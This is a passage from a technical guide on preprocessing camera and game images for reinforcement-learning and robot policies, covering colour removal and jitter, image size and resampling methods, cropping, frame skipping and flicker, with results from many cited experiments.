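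*Feature Dropout* (2022) similarly argues that image encoders need colour for many tasks, such as identifying bird species, and that augmentation during training can turn images from different classes into the same image, which it calls an "augmentation collision". It adds that anyone who wanted a network to ignore colour could convert every image to grey. People usually don't, because colour is useful for many later tasks.

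The clearest evidence of harm comes from tasks where colour decides the action. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent had to jump over a red obstacle but strike a green one. Agents trained with random colour changes solved 99.6% of the green test tasks but 6.2% of the red ones. The red tasks were hard even without random colour changes, as agents trained with ordinary methods to prevent overfitting solved 19.5% of them and 100% of the green ones. Adding random colour changes to the paper's own method also lowered its success rate on the red tasks, from 37.9% to 29.8%.

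Watanabe and colleagues found a larger effect on a real robot arm. They trained SmolVLA on 240 demonstrations of picking up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. One version had no augmentation. Another had jitter in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, with hue shifts of up to 180° either way. A third had the same jitter but with hue fixed. Each version made 80 attempts under normal lighting, and the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

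| Training | Success | Wrong ball | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| Jitter including hue | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| Jitter with hue fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 |

The version with hue jitter was good at grasping but chose which ball to grasp almost at random. The version with hue fixed never took the wrong ball. Its training multiplied each image's saturation by a random factor between 0 and 4, so about one image in twenty had less than a fifth of its normal saturation. The policy evidently learned to use colour despite these nearly grey images.

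Watanabe and colleagues froze SmolVLA's vision encoder during training, so all three versions had the same encoder. The third version could tell the balls apart, so the encoder probably still represented colour, and the harmful jitter probably taught the part of the network that chooses actions to disregard it. The paper instead describes the jitter as turning the encoder into something like a greyscale processor.

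The result doesn't show that all colour jitter is harmful. The hue range was ten times the default of ±18° in the software they used, and a shift of 18° can't turn red into blue. Fixing hue also didn't help every model. They repeated the experiment with π0.5, a larger robot policy, which succeeded in 47.5% of attempts without augmentation and 51.3% with hue fixed. Most failures in both cases came from taking the wrong ball. They suspect that its earlier training explains this. It also received smaller images, but they didn't test whether that mattered.

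Jitter can be useful when colour is irrelevant. On LIBERO-Spatial, random coloured spotlights cut the ordinary SmolVLA's success rate from 81.2% to 15.4%, while the version trained with full jitter succeeded 77.4% of the time. In *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), colour jitter raised agents' average scores on three Procgen games with unfamiliar backgrounds by 7% to 20%, depending on how it was used in training. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) reports that adding a random network layer that changes the colours cut the generalisation gap from 84.2% to 1.7% on a task where an agent catches a ball in a cup. The paper also warns that such methods can lower performance on the original task.

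*RoboBERT* (2025) uses colour jitter to make a robot policy rely less on colour, on the grounds that edges, shapes and textures carry more of the relevant information. That may be true on average but wrong for a task that depends on the colour of a single lamp.

Other reported effects are mixed or close to zero. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) found that colour jitter slightly improved a simulated pick-and-place task. It also reports that in the earlier *Factor World* experiments, colour jitter worsened generalisation overall, except when the training scenes varied very little.

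Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, trained policies on seven LIBERO tasks with two cameras. Adding separate white-balance and brightness jitter to each camera raised success by an estimated 1.9 percentage points (90% interval −0.95 to 4.95). Recolouring the target independently in each view, rather than the same way in both, raised it by an estimated 1.85 points (interval −0.69 to 4.63), though both intervals include small losses.

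These findings don't conflict with the two-ball experiment. The seven tasks include putting a wine bottle on a rack and a book in a caddy, and none requires choosing between identical shapes by colour, so a policy could ignore colour completely without performing worse. Results on such tasks don't show whether it is safe to remove colour when a robot has to respond to the colour of a lamp.

### What the alternatives cost

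Keeping full colour is the simplest remedy. It triples the standard Atari input from 28,224 numbers to 84,672, and a store of a million frames grows from about 7 gigabytes to 21. In the small network of 2013, the calculations per decision roughly double, because the first layer already accounts for more than half of them. In a large network, the extra computation is a much smaller share of the total. Many vision-language models take three colour channels as input, so greyscale would save nothing.

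Colour takes up memory that could be used for something else, such as more frames. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom*, Hafner (2016) averaged the three colour channels into one and stacked six frames, which took as much space as two colour frames. He expected motion to matter more than colour but said that he hadn't tested this. A compromise is to keep the latest frame in colour and the previous three in grey, which takes half the space of four colour frames. This works for a lamp that stays lit for three seconds, because the policy can see its colour in the latest frame alone.

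Full colour also leaves the policy vulnerable to changes in lighting and to software that swaps the red and blue channels. Colour jitter that leaves hue unchanged can help with lighting. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) describes another option, a network whose layers recognise the same shape in different hues while keeping track of the hue. In the paper's tests, ordinary colour jitter made a network about as robust to hue shifts as one with grey inputs. The colour equivariant networks were considerably more robust than ordinary ones, even without jitter. These tests were on image classification, so the benefit for policies is unproven.

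Keeping a single colour channel, or combining the channels with different weights, needs no more memory or computation than standard greyscale. The table shows how several conversions change the four colours from the start of this section. The last column gives the smallest difference between any two of the converted colours.

| Conversion | Red lamp | Green lamp | Green object | Blue background | Smallest gap |
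|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 76 | 76 | 113 | 18 | 0 |
| Plain average | 85 | 43 | 81 | 53 | 4 |
| Red channel only | 255 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green channel only | 0 | 130 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue channel only | 0 | 0 | 64 | 160 | 0 |
| 0.7G + 0.3B | 0 | 91 | 145 | 48 | 43 |

If only the lamp matters, the red channel is ideal because the two lamps have values of 255 and 0. The green channel distinguishes the two lamps from each other and the object from its background, but a red lamp in front of that background would disappear. The fitted weights in the last row keep all four colours at least 43 levels apart.

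Fitted weights suit only the colours the builder considered. With 0.7G + 0.3B, for example, pure red looks the same as black. A change in lighting can also undo the separation. At half the light, the green object drops from 145 to 73, only 18 levels below the green lamp. The builder therefore needs stable colours and lighting, and has to recalculate the weights for each new object.

A separate mask for each type of object takes more work. In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Li, Sycara and Iyer gave agents an extra channel for each type, in which a pixel is 1 if it belongs to that type of object and 0 otherwise. They compared four algorithms with and without these masks on five Atari games. Scores rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, by amounts ranging from under 1% to 34%, and fell by about 1% in the other two. The largest gains were in Ms. Pac-Man, which has six types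 of object.

Li and colleagues produced the object masks from handmade templates, and the detector missed between 4% and 12% of objects, depending on the game. They added the masks to the colour image, so the agent could still see objects that the detector missed. Masks could also replace the image to save memory, but each type of object needs its own channel, so four types take more memory than full colour for a single frame. Masks make most sense when objects always look the same or when a reliable detector already exists.

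### When greyscale is safe

Greyscale is safe for telling two situations apart if they still differ in brightness by clearly more than the noise in the worst lighting the policy will encounter. It is also safe if shape or position distinguishes them at every site. A builder can check the brightness difference by applying the greyscale formula to pixels from both situations. A builder who chooses greyscale has to train the policy on grey images from the start.

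Greyscale doesn't protect a policy from colour changes, because changing a colour usually changes its brightness too. For example, recolouring the players in Boxing ruined the scores of agents that received greyscale frames.

For the robot arm, the glove differs from the bench by 15 grey levels and the notch in the part by 30, so both should remain visible in grey images if camera noise is only two or three levels. The lamp's state is lost without colour. The builder can keep colour and leave hue out of any augmentation, or read the lamp's state from the machine's controller and use grey images for everything else.

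## Choosing image size and resizing method

The builder has to decide how many pixels the policy's images should have. The Atari pipeline shrinks a grey frame from 210 rows and 160 columns to 84 by 84, so each output pixel covers 2.5 rows and about 1.9 columns, or about 4.76 original pixels. The image size limits how much detail can survive, and the resampling method, the rule for computing the new pixels from the old ones, affects which details do.

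### Three ways to shrink an Atari frame

Each method starts by working out where an output pixel falls on the original frame. With rows numbered from 0, the centre of output row i falls at 2.5 × (i + 0.5) − 0.5, which puts the first four output rows at 0.75, 3.25, 5.75 and 8.25. (Some libraries place the centres differently, which changes the rows that suffer.)

Nearest-neighbour resampling copies only the closest original pixel, so the first four output rows come from rows 1, 3, 6 and 8. The method keeps 84 of 210 rows and 84 of 160 columns. A one-pixel object therefore survives at full brightness in 21% of its possible positions and vanishes in the rest. If it falls down the screen one row at a time, in a column that the method keeps, it shows in two rows out of every five and seems to blink. An object must be at least three rows high and two columns wide to appear in every position.

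Bilinear resampling computes each output pixel from the two closest rows and two closest columns, with more weight on the closer ones. The first output row takes 25% of its value from row 0 and 75% from row 1, and the second takes 75% from row 3 and 25% from row 4, so row 2 contributes nothing. The same happens to every fifth row after it (7, 12, 17 and so on), and a horizontal line confined to one of these rows disappears, however bright it is. Every column contributes something, because the output columns are less than two original columns apart. But column 9 never supplies more than 7% of an output pixel, so a white vertical line there comes out at a grey value of 18.

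Smoothing the frame before bilinear resampling can avoid these gaps and gives a result close to area averaging. Libraries use the name "bilinear" both with and without this smoothing, so a builder has to check which version runs.

Area averaging sets each output pixel to the mean of every original pixel it covers, weighted by the fraction covered. This dims small objects. Each output pixel here covers 4.76 original pixels, so a two-pixel white object on a black background that lies inside one output pixel falls from 255 to 255 × 2 / 4.76, or about 107. A single white pixel falls to 54, and if it straddles the corner where four output pixels meet, the brightest of the four reaches 14.

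The table gives the brightest output value that each method produces for a white object on black:

| Method | One white pixel | White block, 3 rows by 2 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 255 in 21% of positions, otherwise 0 | 255 |
| Bilinear without smoothing | 0 to 187 | 105 to 255 |
| Area averaging | 14 to 54 | 80 to 255 |

Even a value of 14 stands out against black. But if a one-pixel object is only 15 grey levels brighter than its background, area averaging reduces the difference to 3 levels at best and to less than 1 at worst, which rounding to whole numbers can erase. Averaging over 4.76 pixels also reduces independent noise, but only by a factor of about 2.2, while it reduces the contrast of a one-pixel object by a factor of at least 4.76.

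Coarse sampling can also create detail that the original frame lacks. This and the missing lines are both forms of aliasing. Suppose the rows of a frame alternate between white and black, with the odd rows white. Nearest-neighbour resampling copies rows 1, 3, 6, 8, 11 and 13, so the output rows are white, white, black, black, white and white. The fine stripes have become broad bars, which shift when the camera moves. Bilinear resampling produces the same bars in greys of 191 and 64, and area averaging leaves faint bars of 153 and 102.

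For ordinary images, area averaging is the safest default of the three, because a small object with strong contrast always leaves a trace. It is the wrong choice for images whose values are labels. If 1 means "part", 2 means "bench" and 3 means "hand", averaging a part pixel with a hand pixel gives 2, which wrongly labels the result as bench. Nearest-neighbour resampling at least uses only labels already in the image. When the policy needs to see a small bright dot, as in Venture, keeping the brightest pixel of each block before shrinking preserves more than any of the three methods, but it erases a single dark pixel on a light background.

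### Cropping and squeezing

Cropping removes part of the image completely. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues shrank the frame from 210 rows to 110, then cropped out 26 of those, which correspond to about 50 original rows. If a game shows the player's fuel in that strip, two screens that differ only in fuel become the same input. The rest of the frame keeps more detail because each output row covers only 1.9 original rows, so even plain bilinear resampling skips none of them. The later version resizes the whole frame instead, which keeps the strip but loses every fifth row if plain bilinear resampling is used.

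Cropping can also delay when a robot's policy sees something. Suppose a camera takes images of 640 by 480 pixels that cover 600 mm of a bench from left to right. Keeping only the central square removes 75 mm from each side, so a hand reaching in from the side at half a metre per second appears 0.15 seconds later than it would in the full image. For comparison, the hand in the robot arm's list might be near the gripper for only 0.3 seconds.

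Squeezing an image changes the shapes in it. A 20 by 20 pixel object in an Atari frame becomes 10.5 pixels wide and 8 high, and a ball moving at 45° appears to move at 37°. A network can learn the squeezed shapes because the distortion is the same in every frame. But if a pipeline squeezes images of different proportions into the same square, objects with different shapes can end up looking the same. Resizing a 640 by 480 image to 224 by 224 makes a 60 by 60 pixel object 21 pixels wide and 28 high. An object 45 pixels wide and 60 high in a 480 by 480 image ends up the same size. A robot that has to handle square and narrow parts differently could then confuse them.

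Adding blank bars before resizing keeps the proportions but leaves fewer pixels for the picture. When a 640 by 480 image is resized this way to 224 by 224, a quarter of the square is blank, and the picture gets 168 rows instead of 224.

### Procgen-HD: more detail in the same games

Trumpp and colleagues systematically tested how image size affects reinforcement learning. They built Procgen-HD, a version of the Procgen games that draws each scene directly at the size the user chooses, so a larger image shows the same part of the game in more detail. In the smaller images, it is hard to see which way the player's fish faces in Bigfish or which way the player's aircraft faces in Starpilot.

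They trained agents on all 16 games at 48, 64, 80, 96 and 112 pixels per side, with five training runs for each game. In the main experiment, each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. They then tested it on 2,500 episodes with levels drawn from the game's full range, nearly all of them new to the agent. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 is the best possible score.

The benefit depended on the network's image encoder. Impala, a widely used encoder, passes the output of its image filters at every position to the next layer, so that layer grows with the number of pixels. In one version for 96-pixel images, that layer holds 80% of the network's 4.4 million parameters. Impoola has the same filters but averages each filter's output over all positions before passing it on. The matching version has 0.9 million parameters at any image size.

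Impoola's average score rose with image size and reached 0.674 at 112 pixels. Impala's best score was 0.527, at 80 pixels, and it did worse with larger images. Both encoders received the same images, so the images alone can't explain Impala's decline. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that Impala's oversized layer is the cause. Adding a fourth block of filters, which shrinks the input to that layer, let Impala gain from larger images too, which supports their explanation. With harder levels and four times as much training, both encoders improved when the image size went from 64 to 96 pixels.

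Scores improved mostly on the unfamiliar test levels. Training scores were already around 0.9 and had little room to rise. In the widest version of Impoola, the gap between training and test scores shrank from about 0.3 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112.

The gains also varied by game. Dodgeball and Starpilot, where the player has to follow small moving objects, gained the most, along with Maze and Heist, which have small or distant keys and passages. Coinrun, Chaser and Jumper gained little, because 64 pixels already show their obstacles clearly. Trumpp and colleagues tested only Starpilot at sizes up to 256 pixels, on the harder levels, and its score kept improving up to 224, more than three times the standard size. The average over all 16 games therefore understates how much a task with small objects can lose at 64 pixels.

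Going from 64 to 112 pixels tripled the number of pixels and made training take about 2.7 times as long. For one version of the network, memory use grew from about 16 gigabytes to nearly 30. A larger image also gives the network more positions to process, so part of the gain could come from extra computation rather than finer detail. *PaliGemma* separated the two effects by enlarging small images, which adds computation without adding detail, but the main Procgen-HD comparison has no such control. Still, extra computation alone would not explain why the gains were largest in games with small objects.

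### RoboTeam: when a pixel is larger than the tolerance

A robot that places objects has to detect where they are as well as whether they are present. In *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents control between 4 and 16 simulated robot arms on 36 long tasks. The agents run on general-purpose models that receive camera images, write code and send commands to the arms, and the simulation keeps running while the models compute. In one type of task, Mosaic, the arms build a picture from coloured cubes. At the two harder levels, the centre of each cube must be within 6 mm of the centre of its cell.

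The cameras normally deliver images of 1280 by 800 pixels. In the low-resolution condition, the program averaged each block of 10 by 10 pixels into one (area averaging), producing images of 128 by 80. All the results below come from the model gpt-6.1-sol. In the "adaptive" system, one agent decides when to create helpers. In the "single" system, one agent controls every arm.

| What the agents received | System | Tasks completed | Grasps that failed |
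|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 1280 × 800 | Adaptive | 28 of 36 | 23% |
| Images of 1280 × 800 | Single | 27 of 36 | 33% |
| Images of 1280 × 800, no code tools | Adaptive | 13 of 36 | 31% |
| Images of 128 × 80 | Adaptive | 14 of 36 | 41% |
| Exact object positions, no images | Single | 36 of 36 | 0.3% |

Shrinking the images halved the number of completed tasks. The agents completed 15 tasks with the large images that they failed with the small ones, and the reverse happened for one task. At low resolution they completed no Mosaic tasks, and on the hardest level of all four task types they completed 2 of 12 tasks, down from 10. Fan and colleagues ran the full comparison only once, but they repeated the full-resolution condition twice on those 12 hardest tasks, and the agents completed 8 and 9. The overall drop of 14 tasks is therefore unlikely to be due to luck.

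The last row of the table shows that the tasks were possible and that the model could plan and carry out the movements when given the exact positions of objects. The fair comparison is with the single agent that used images, which completed 27 tasks. Exact positions helped grasping most, reducing failures from one in three to one in 300.

The agents explained what went wrong in notes they wrote during the low-resolution runs. One pixel covered about 14.5 mm, more than twice the 6 mm tolerance. Neighbouring cubes of the same colour merged into one patch, and the digits on a dial became hard to tell apart. In another task, moving a disc's centre by roughly one pixel changed its estimated distance by 110 mm.

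Two positions can look different even when a pixel is larger than the tolerance. When a lone cube moves by 6 mm, the averaged pixel at its edge changes by about 41% of the contrast between the cube and the table, and a program can use that change to locate the cube to a fraction of a pixel. This works only if the edge is visible. Averaging may erase the edge between two red cubes, and if it does, no calculation can recover it. The agents tried enlarging the small images in code, and one noted that this added no resolution.

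Removing the code tools hurt performance about as much as lowering the resolution. Without the tools, the agents still received sharp images but couldn't run programs to measure positions in them. Like Impala in the Procgen games, they had more detail than they could use. Fan and colleagues did not train their model specifically on the small images, so a policy trained at 128 by 80 might do somewhat better than these agents.

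### When larger images change little

The experiments in *VLM4VLA* went the other way. The comparison of adjusted and frozen encoders on CALVIN covered images of 512 and 768 pixels per side as well as 224. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of five, that each policy completed in a row over 1,000 attempts:

| Model and encoder | 224 pixels | 512 pixels | 768 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
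| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, adjusted in training | 3.86 | 3.83 | 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, frozen | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, adjusted in training | 4.06 | 4.06 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, frozen | 2.82 | 2.75 | 2.69 |

Images of 768 by 768 have almost 12 times as many pixels as images of 224 by 224, but they brought no clear benefit, and results got slightly worse with a frozen encoder. The smaller images may already show everything the CALVIN tasks require. Or the larger images may have contained no new detail, which would be the case if they were enlarged from smaller recordings instead of rendered by the simulator at 768 by 768. The comparison lists the input sizes but not the size of the original recordings, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

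In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared image encoders for two-armed robots on two sets of simulated tasks, RoboCasa and RoboTwin. For one encoder, DINOv3, they enlarged stored images from 224 by 224 pixels to 320 by 320. DINOv3 cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and describes each patch with a list of numbers, so the enlargement raised the number of patches from 196 to 400 per camera view without adding any detail from the scene.

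Success rose from 31.2% to 32.4% on RoboCasa and from 30.4% to 34.6% on RoboTwin. Both gains are small, and each result comes from a single training run. When Liang and colleagues trained a policy with another encoder three times on RoboCasa, its success ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. If the larger gain is real, it must come from the finer division of the image or the extra computation, because φ had already discarded the missing detail. A gain like this is therefore not evidence that the camera needs more pixels.

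Averaging inside a network can destroy information about position as thoroughly as resizing does, so copying Impoola may not always help. In the same experiments, when Liang and colleagues averaged all the patches of a view into one, success with DINOv3 on RoboCasa dropped from 31.2% to 6.4%. Impoola also averages over positions but benefits from it, likely because its filters learn the task together with the rest of the network and can adapt to the averaging, while DINOv3 was frozen.

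*Video2Act* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect. Its robot policy uses a video model to find the outlines of objects. Average success on six RoboTwin tasks fell from 54.6% to 52.3% when the video model's input images were reduced from 512 by 768 pixels to 256 by 256. The policy also receives images through a separate encoder, which could supply some of the detail lost from the outlines.

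Together, these results suggest that a larger image helps only when it adds detail the task needs. In Starpilot, it shows projectiles that a smaller image blurs away. In Mosaic, each pixel covers about 1.5 mm instead of 14.5 mm, and the task's tolerance lies between the two. Enlarging an existing recording adds no new detail. A sharper picture of a large drawer handle that was already easy to see adds no useful detail, which may be why *OpenVLA* found no difference between 224 and 384 pixels. Even when the new detail matters, an unsuitable encoder can fail to use it. A finding that higher resolution did not help therefore applies to the objects, recordings and network in that experiment, and gives little reason to expect the same on a task with smaller objects.

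### Calculating a size from the task

The list of distinctions the robot arm needs to make gives each object's size in the camera image. The builder can use these sizes to calculate how much they can shrink the image.

For noticing an object, two output pixels in each direction are enough to keep its full contrast. With area averaging, a rectangular object that is at least two output pixels wide and two high always fills at least one output pixel completely, wherever it falls. For smaller objects, the contrast that remains in the worst position is

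remaining contrast = C × min(1, w/2) × min(1, h/2)

Here C is the contrast in the camera image, and w and h are the object's width and height in output pixels. An object the size of one output pixel can lose three quarters of its contrast if it is centered on the corner where four pixels meet. The remaining contrast should be clearly larger than the noise. The safest comparison is with the noise in the camera image, because averaging reduces random noise but not flickering light.

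Recognising an object takes more pixels than detecting it. Two pixels can show that a label is there, but they are too few to make it readable. If the policy must recognise shapes or text, the builder has to shrink real examples and check whether the shapes remain distinct.

For placing an object, the tolerance should span about three output pixels. This is a rough estimate from the results of Fan and colleagues, and other robots will need a different number. At full resolution, a pixel in their Mosaic tasks covered roughly 1.5 mm. They measured the final positions of 702 cubes in six tasks. Depending on the task, 90% of the cubes lay within 2.3 to 4.5 mm of the right place, or about 1.5 to 3 pixels. That error includes imprecise movements as well as imprecise measurements, and some cells had pockets that guided the cubes.

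Both requirements lead to the same formula:

image width = width of the camera's view × output pixels needed ÷ smallest size that matters

The view and the smallest size can both be in millimetres or both in camera pixels. The same formula gives the image height.

Suppose the robot arm's camera looks straight down and takes 640 by 480 pixel images with a horizontal viewing angle of 56°, like the head camera that Jia and colleagues used. From 565 mm above the bench, it covers an area about 600 mm wide (2 × 565 × tan 28°) and 450 mm in the other direction, so each camera pixel covers 0.94 mm. Suppose also that the arm has to place each part within 3 mm of its target.

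| Need | Size in the camera image | Output pixels needed | Smallest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the hand | 40 × 25 pixels | 2 | 52 × 39 |
| Notice the lamp | 8 × 8 pixels | 2 | 160 × 120 |
| Notice the notch in the part | 5 × 5 pixels | 2 | 256 × 192 |
| Place the part within 3 mm | 3.2 pixels | 3 | 600 × 450 |

The image must be large enough for the most demanding row, so this policy needs almost the full-size camera image. At the Atari size of 84 by 84, the notch's contrast of 30 grey levels could drop to about 4, hardly more than the camera noise of two or three. At 224 by 224, the common size for vision-language models, the hand and the lamp remain visible, and the notch keeps at least 26 of its 30 levels. But each output pixel covers 2.7 mm horizontally, so the 3 mm tolerance is barely wider than one pixel.

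If the arm always places parts in the same area, two 224 by 224 images may be enough to replace a single 600 by 450 image, with 37% as many pixels in total. One image is the whole view after shrinking, and the other is a crop of the placing area without any shrinking. The crop covers 210 mm of the bench at 0.94 mm per pixel, which satisfies the last row of the table. The shrunken view still shows the hand and the lamp outside the crop. The crop has to cover every place where the robot might put a part, including any that a later customer asks for.

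The camera limits how much detail the policy can receive. For a tolerance of 1 mm, the formula gives an image width of 1,800 pixels, but this camera's images are only 640 pixels wide. Enlarging them would not add the missing detail. The builder would need to use a higher-resolution camera, add a second one on the robot's wrist, or mount the existing one about a third as far from the bench, which would shrink its view proportionally.

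The builder should choose the image size for the worst case in the list. An object twice as far from the camera is half as wide in the image, so a lamp that is 8 pixels wide on the nearest machine may be only 4 on one across the room, and the smallest safe image doubles in each dimension, from 160 by 120 to 320 by 240. If the budget allows a second training run, the builder can train one policy at the calculated size and another at the next size up, then compare them on the smallest and most distant objects. An average over all tasks could hide the difference, as the average over the Procgen games nearly did for Starpilot.

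## Choosing which frames to keep and how to clip numbers

Image size limits the detail in each frame. Most pipelines also pass on only some of the frames from a camera or game, so the builder has to choose which ones reach the policy. The builder also has to choose limits for clipping numeric readings, because those limits determine which values the policy can distinguish.

### How the skip, the maximum and the stack fit together

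The standard Atari pipeline uses a frame skip of four and merges the last two frames of each group. If we number the frames from 0, the first full stack contains the merged pairs 2–3, 6–7, 10–11 and 14–15. At the next decision, 18–19 replaces 2–3, so consecutive stacks share three of their four images. danieltakeshi (2016), in *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*, found DeepMind's descriptions ambiguous and learned that the stacks overlap only by reading the code of a reimplementation.

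Skipping frames also makes motion easier to detect. A ball that moves one column of the original image per frame moves three columns across a stack of four consecutive frames, or 1.6 pixels after resizing to 84 by 84. With a skip of four, it moves 12 columns across the stack, or 6.3 pixels.

### Objects that blink

Because of limits in the console's hardware, Atari games sometimes blink, as *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) explains. Suppose a game draws a laser only on odd frames, and the pipeline keeps single frames without merging any:

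| Skip | Frames kept | Frames that show the laser |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 4, 8, 12 | None |
| 4, starting one frame later | 1, 5, 9, 13 | All |
| 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 3 and 9 |

With an even skip, this laser appears in every kept frame or in none, depending on the starting frame. With an odd skip, it appears in every other kept frame, so every stack of four contains it twice. In general, if an object appears once every p frames, a skip that shares no factor with p other than 1 will eventually keep a frame that contains it.

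Mnih and colleagues ran into this problem in Space Invaders. They used a skip of four in their other six games, but noticed that here it "makes the lasers invisible because of the period at which they blink". They changed the skip to three, which was the only setting that differed between games. They don't give a score for a skip of four, so we don't know how much the invisible lasers would have lowered it. Even with the lasers visible, DQN averaged 581 points, against 3,690 for a human expert.

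Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner that observes only every d-th step can still estimate the long-run value of a fixed policy correctly. The proof assumes that the process has no fixed cycle, because otherwise some states might occur only between observations. For example, a warning lamp that flashes once a second looks permanently on or permanently off to a robot's policy that receives one image a second.

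Varying the frame skip keeps a flickering object from being hidden in every observation, but it can still be missing from some. According to danieltakeshi, OpenAI's 2016 Atari environments repeated each action for two, three or four frames at random and didn't merge frames. If the three lengths are equally likely, about 15% of four-frame stacks would not show a laser drawn only on odd frames.

A better fix is to merge two consecutive frames by taking the larger value of each pixel. One of the two frames is always odd, so a bright laser drawn only on odd frames against a dark background appears in every merged image. This fix fails for slower blinking. If a game draws an object on one frame in four and the skip is also four, the merged pairs either always include the object or never do.

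The maximum can also erase dark objects. Suppose an object is w pixels wide and moves sideways by d pixels between the two frames. If it is brighter than the background, it becomes w + d pixels wide in the merged image. If it is darker, only the pixels it covers in both frames stay dark, so its width shrinks to w − d. A dark ball two pixels wide that moves two pixels per frame disappears, as does a stationary dark object that blinks and so appears in only one of the two frames.

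Taking the minimum instead preserves dark objects and erases bright ones. Averaging the two frames keeps both, but at half the contrast where they don't overlap. Objects in a robot's camera footage don't appear only on alternate frames, so a builder adapting an Atari pipeline for a robot should normally leave out the maximum.

### How often the policy needs an image

The best frame skip varies widely between games. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, used an evolutionary method to train small networks that received the objects on the screen rather than its pixels. They compared four skips in six games. The scores below average five runs, and each run counts its best episode:

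| Game | Best skip of the four | Time between decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 | 0.02 seconds | 15.4 |
| Breakout | 0 | 0.02 seconds | 34.2 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 0.35 seconds | 3,380 |
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1 second | 1,663 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1 second | 1,912 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 3 seconds | 2,258 |

(They count only the extra frames, so their skip of 0 is a skip of one in the DQN convention. A builder should check which convention a library uses.)

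Agents need fine movements to meet the ball in Pong and Breakout, and Breakout agents with a skip of 180 frames always scored 0. But in Seaquest, the best agents made one decision every three seconds. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* also found that agents could play Seaquest with long skips, scoring 2,064 at a skip of 8 and 2,093 at a skip of 30. Those agents read the console's memory directly, so blinking images can't explain the result.

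The benefit probably comes from holding an action for longer, which shortens the chain of decisions between an action and its reward. If rewards lose 1% of their value per frame, the learner effectively looks about 100 frames ahead. That is 100 decisions without skipping but only about 25 with a skip of four. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues weigh this gain against what they call the price of inertia:

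Δ = max over s and a of [Q\*(s,a) − Q\*(s,aa)]

Here Q\*(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a once and then acting as well as possible, and Q\*(s,aa) is the expected reward for taking it twice before doing so. Δ is small when situations change gradually and mistakes are easy to correct. For a robot that must stop at a red lamp, Δ can be as large as the penalty of 10, because the lamp may change just before the robot repeats "go".

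A pipeline can repeat an action over several frames without discarding any of them. In his Doom experiments, Hafner repeated each action while collecting a new stack of frames, then gave the agent the whole stack. He also tried replacing each frame with its difference from the previous one and saw no particular change in behaviour. With a fixed camera, this differencing would be risky because a stationary object produces a difference of zero and vanishes.

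Robot policies often plan several actions from one image, which is a form of frame skipping. *SmolVLA* (2025) reports that its policy succeeded in 80.3% of attempts on LIBERO with a new image for every action, 82.8% with one every 10 actions, 70.8% with one every 30 and 51.8% with one every 50. At LIBERO's usual 20 actions a second, 50 actions take 2.5 seconds.

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) took policies trained at 20 actions a second and ran them at other rates. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions from each image, so it normally receives a new image every 0.4 seconds. At 5 actions a second, it receives one every 1.6 seconds, and its success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 97.0% to 2.2%. The success rate of a stronger policy, π0.5, fell from 98.4% to 31.6%. The arm could still move at about 94% of its normal speed, and the objects in these tasks don't move by themselves.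 Cui and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to acting on outdated images, although the unfamiliar rate also compressed movements such as closing the gripper.

Old images hurt a policy more when objects are moving. *RAVEL* (2026) separates the age of an image from the interval between updates. Its experiment paused the simulator while the model computed, and used the same 450 episodes for every setting. With images two steps old and an update every two steps, the policy succeeded in 46.9% of episodes. Success fell to 38.2% when updates came every eight steps, and to 31.1% when updates still came every two steps but the images were eight steps old. A pipeline that delivers many images late can therefore do worse than one that delivers fewer images promptly.

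Raising the action rate without adding images can lower a policy's success rate. In *DAM-VLA* (2026), a robot policy averaged 41.0% success, but only 21.9% when its developers raised the rate to 100 actions a second and repeated camera frames to match. Its success at sweeping fell from 100% to 53.3%. Repeating frames paired identical images with different actions, which the original recordings did not do, and the policy learned small, hesitant movements.

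General-purpose models that process video often sample it much more sparsely. *Beyond Description* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro samples one frame a second by default and Qwen3-VL samples two. It also tested Gemini at up to 8 frames a second and Qwen at up to 16, and concluded that its questions about physical actions remained difficult even with denser sampling. Extra frames, like larger images, help only if they contain information the model lacks and can use.

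In fast games, important changes can happen between the frames a model sees. In the Atari game Assault, an enemy projectile can reach the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears, so *AtariBench* (2026) lets models act ten times a second. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) gives its models one frame a second and acknowledges that an enemy may change direction between frames. A high frame rate can't make up for a slow model. In *AutoPILOT* (2026), the median call to GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort takes 6.1 seconds, and a projectile that looked harmless may reach the player before the call finishes.

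If an event lasts D seconds and an image arrives every T seconds, the chance that at least one image shows the event is D/T, or 1 if D is larger. At one frame a second, the projectile in Assault would appear in only about 20% of cases. To guarantee enough images of the shortest event, the builder needs

longest safe interval = shortest duration ÷ images needed

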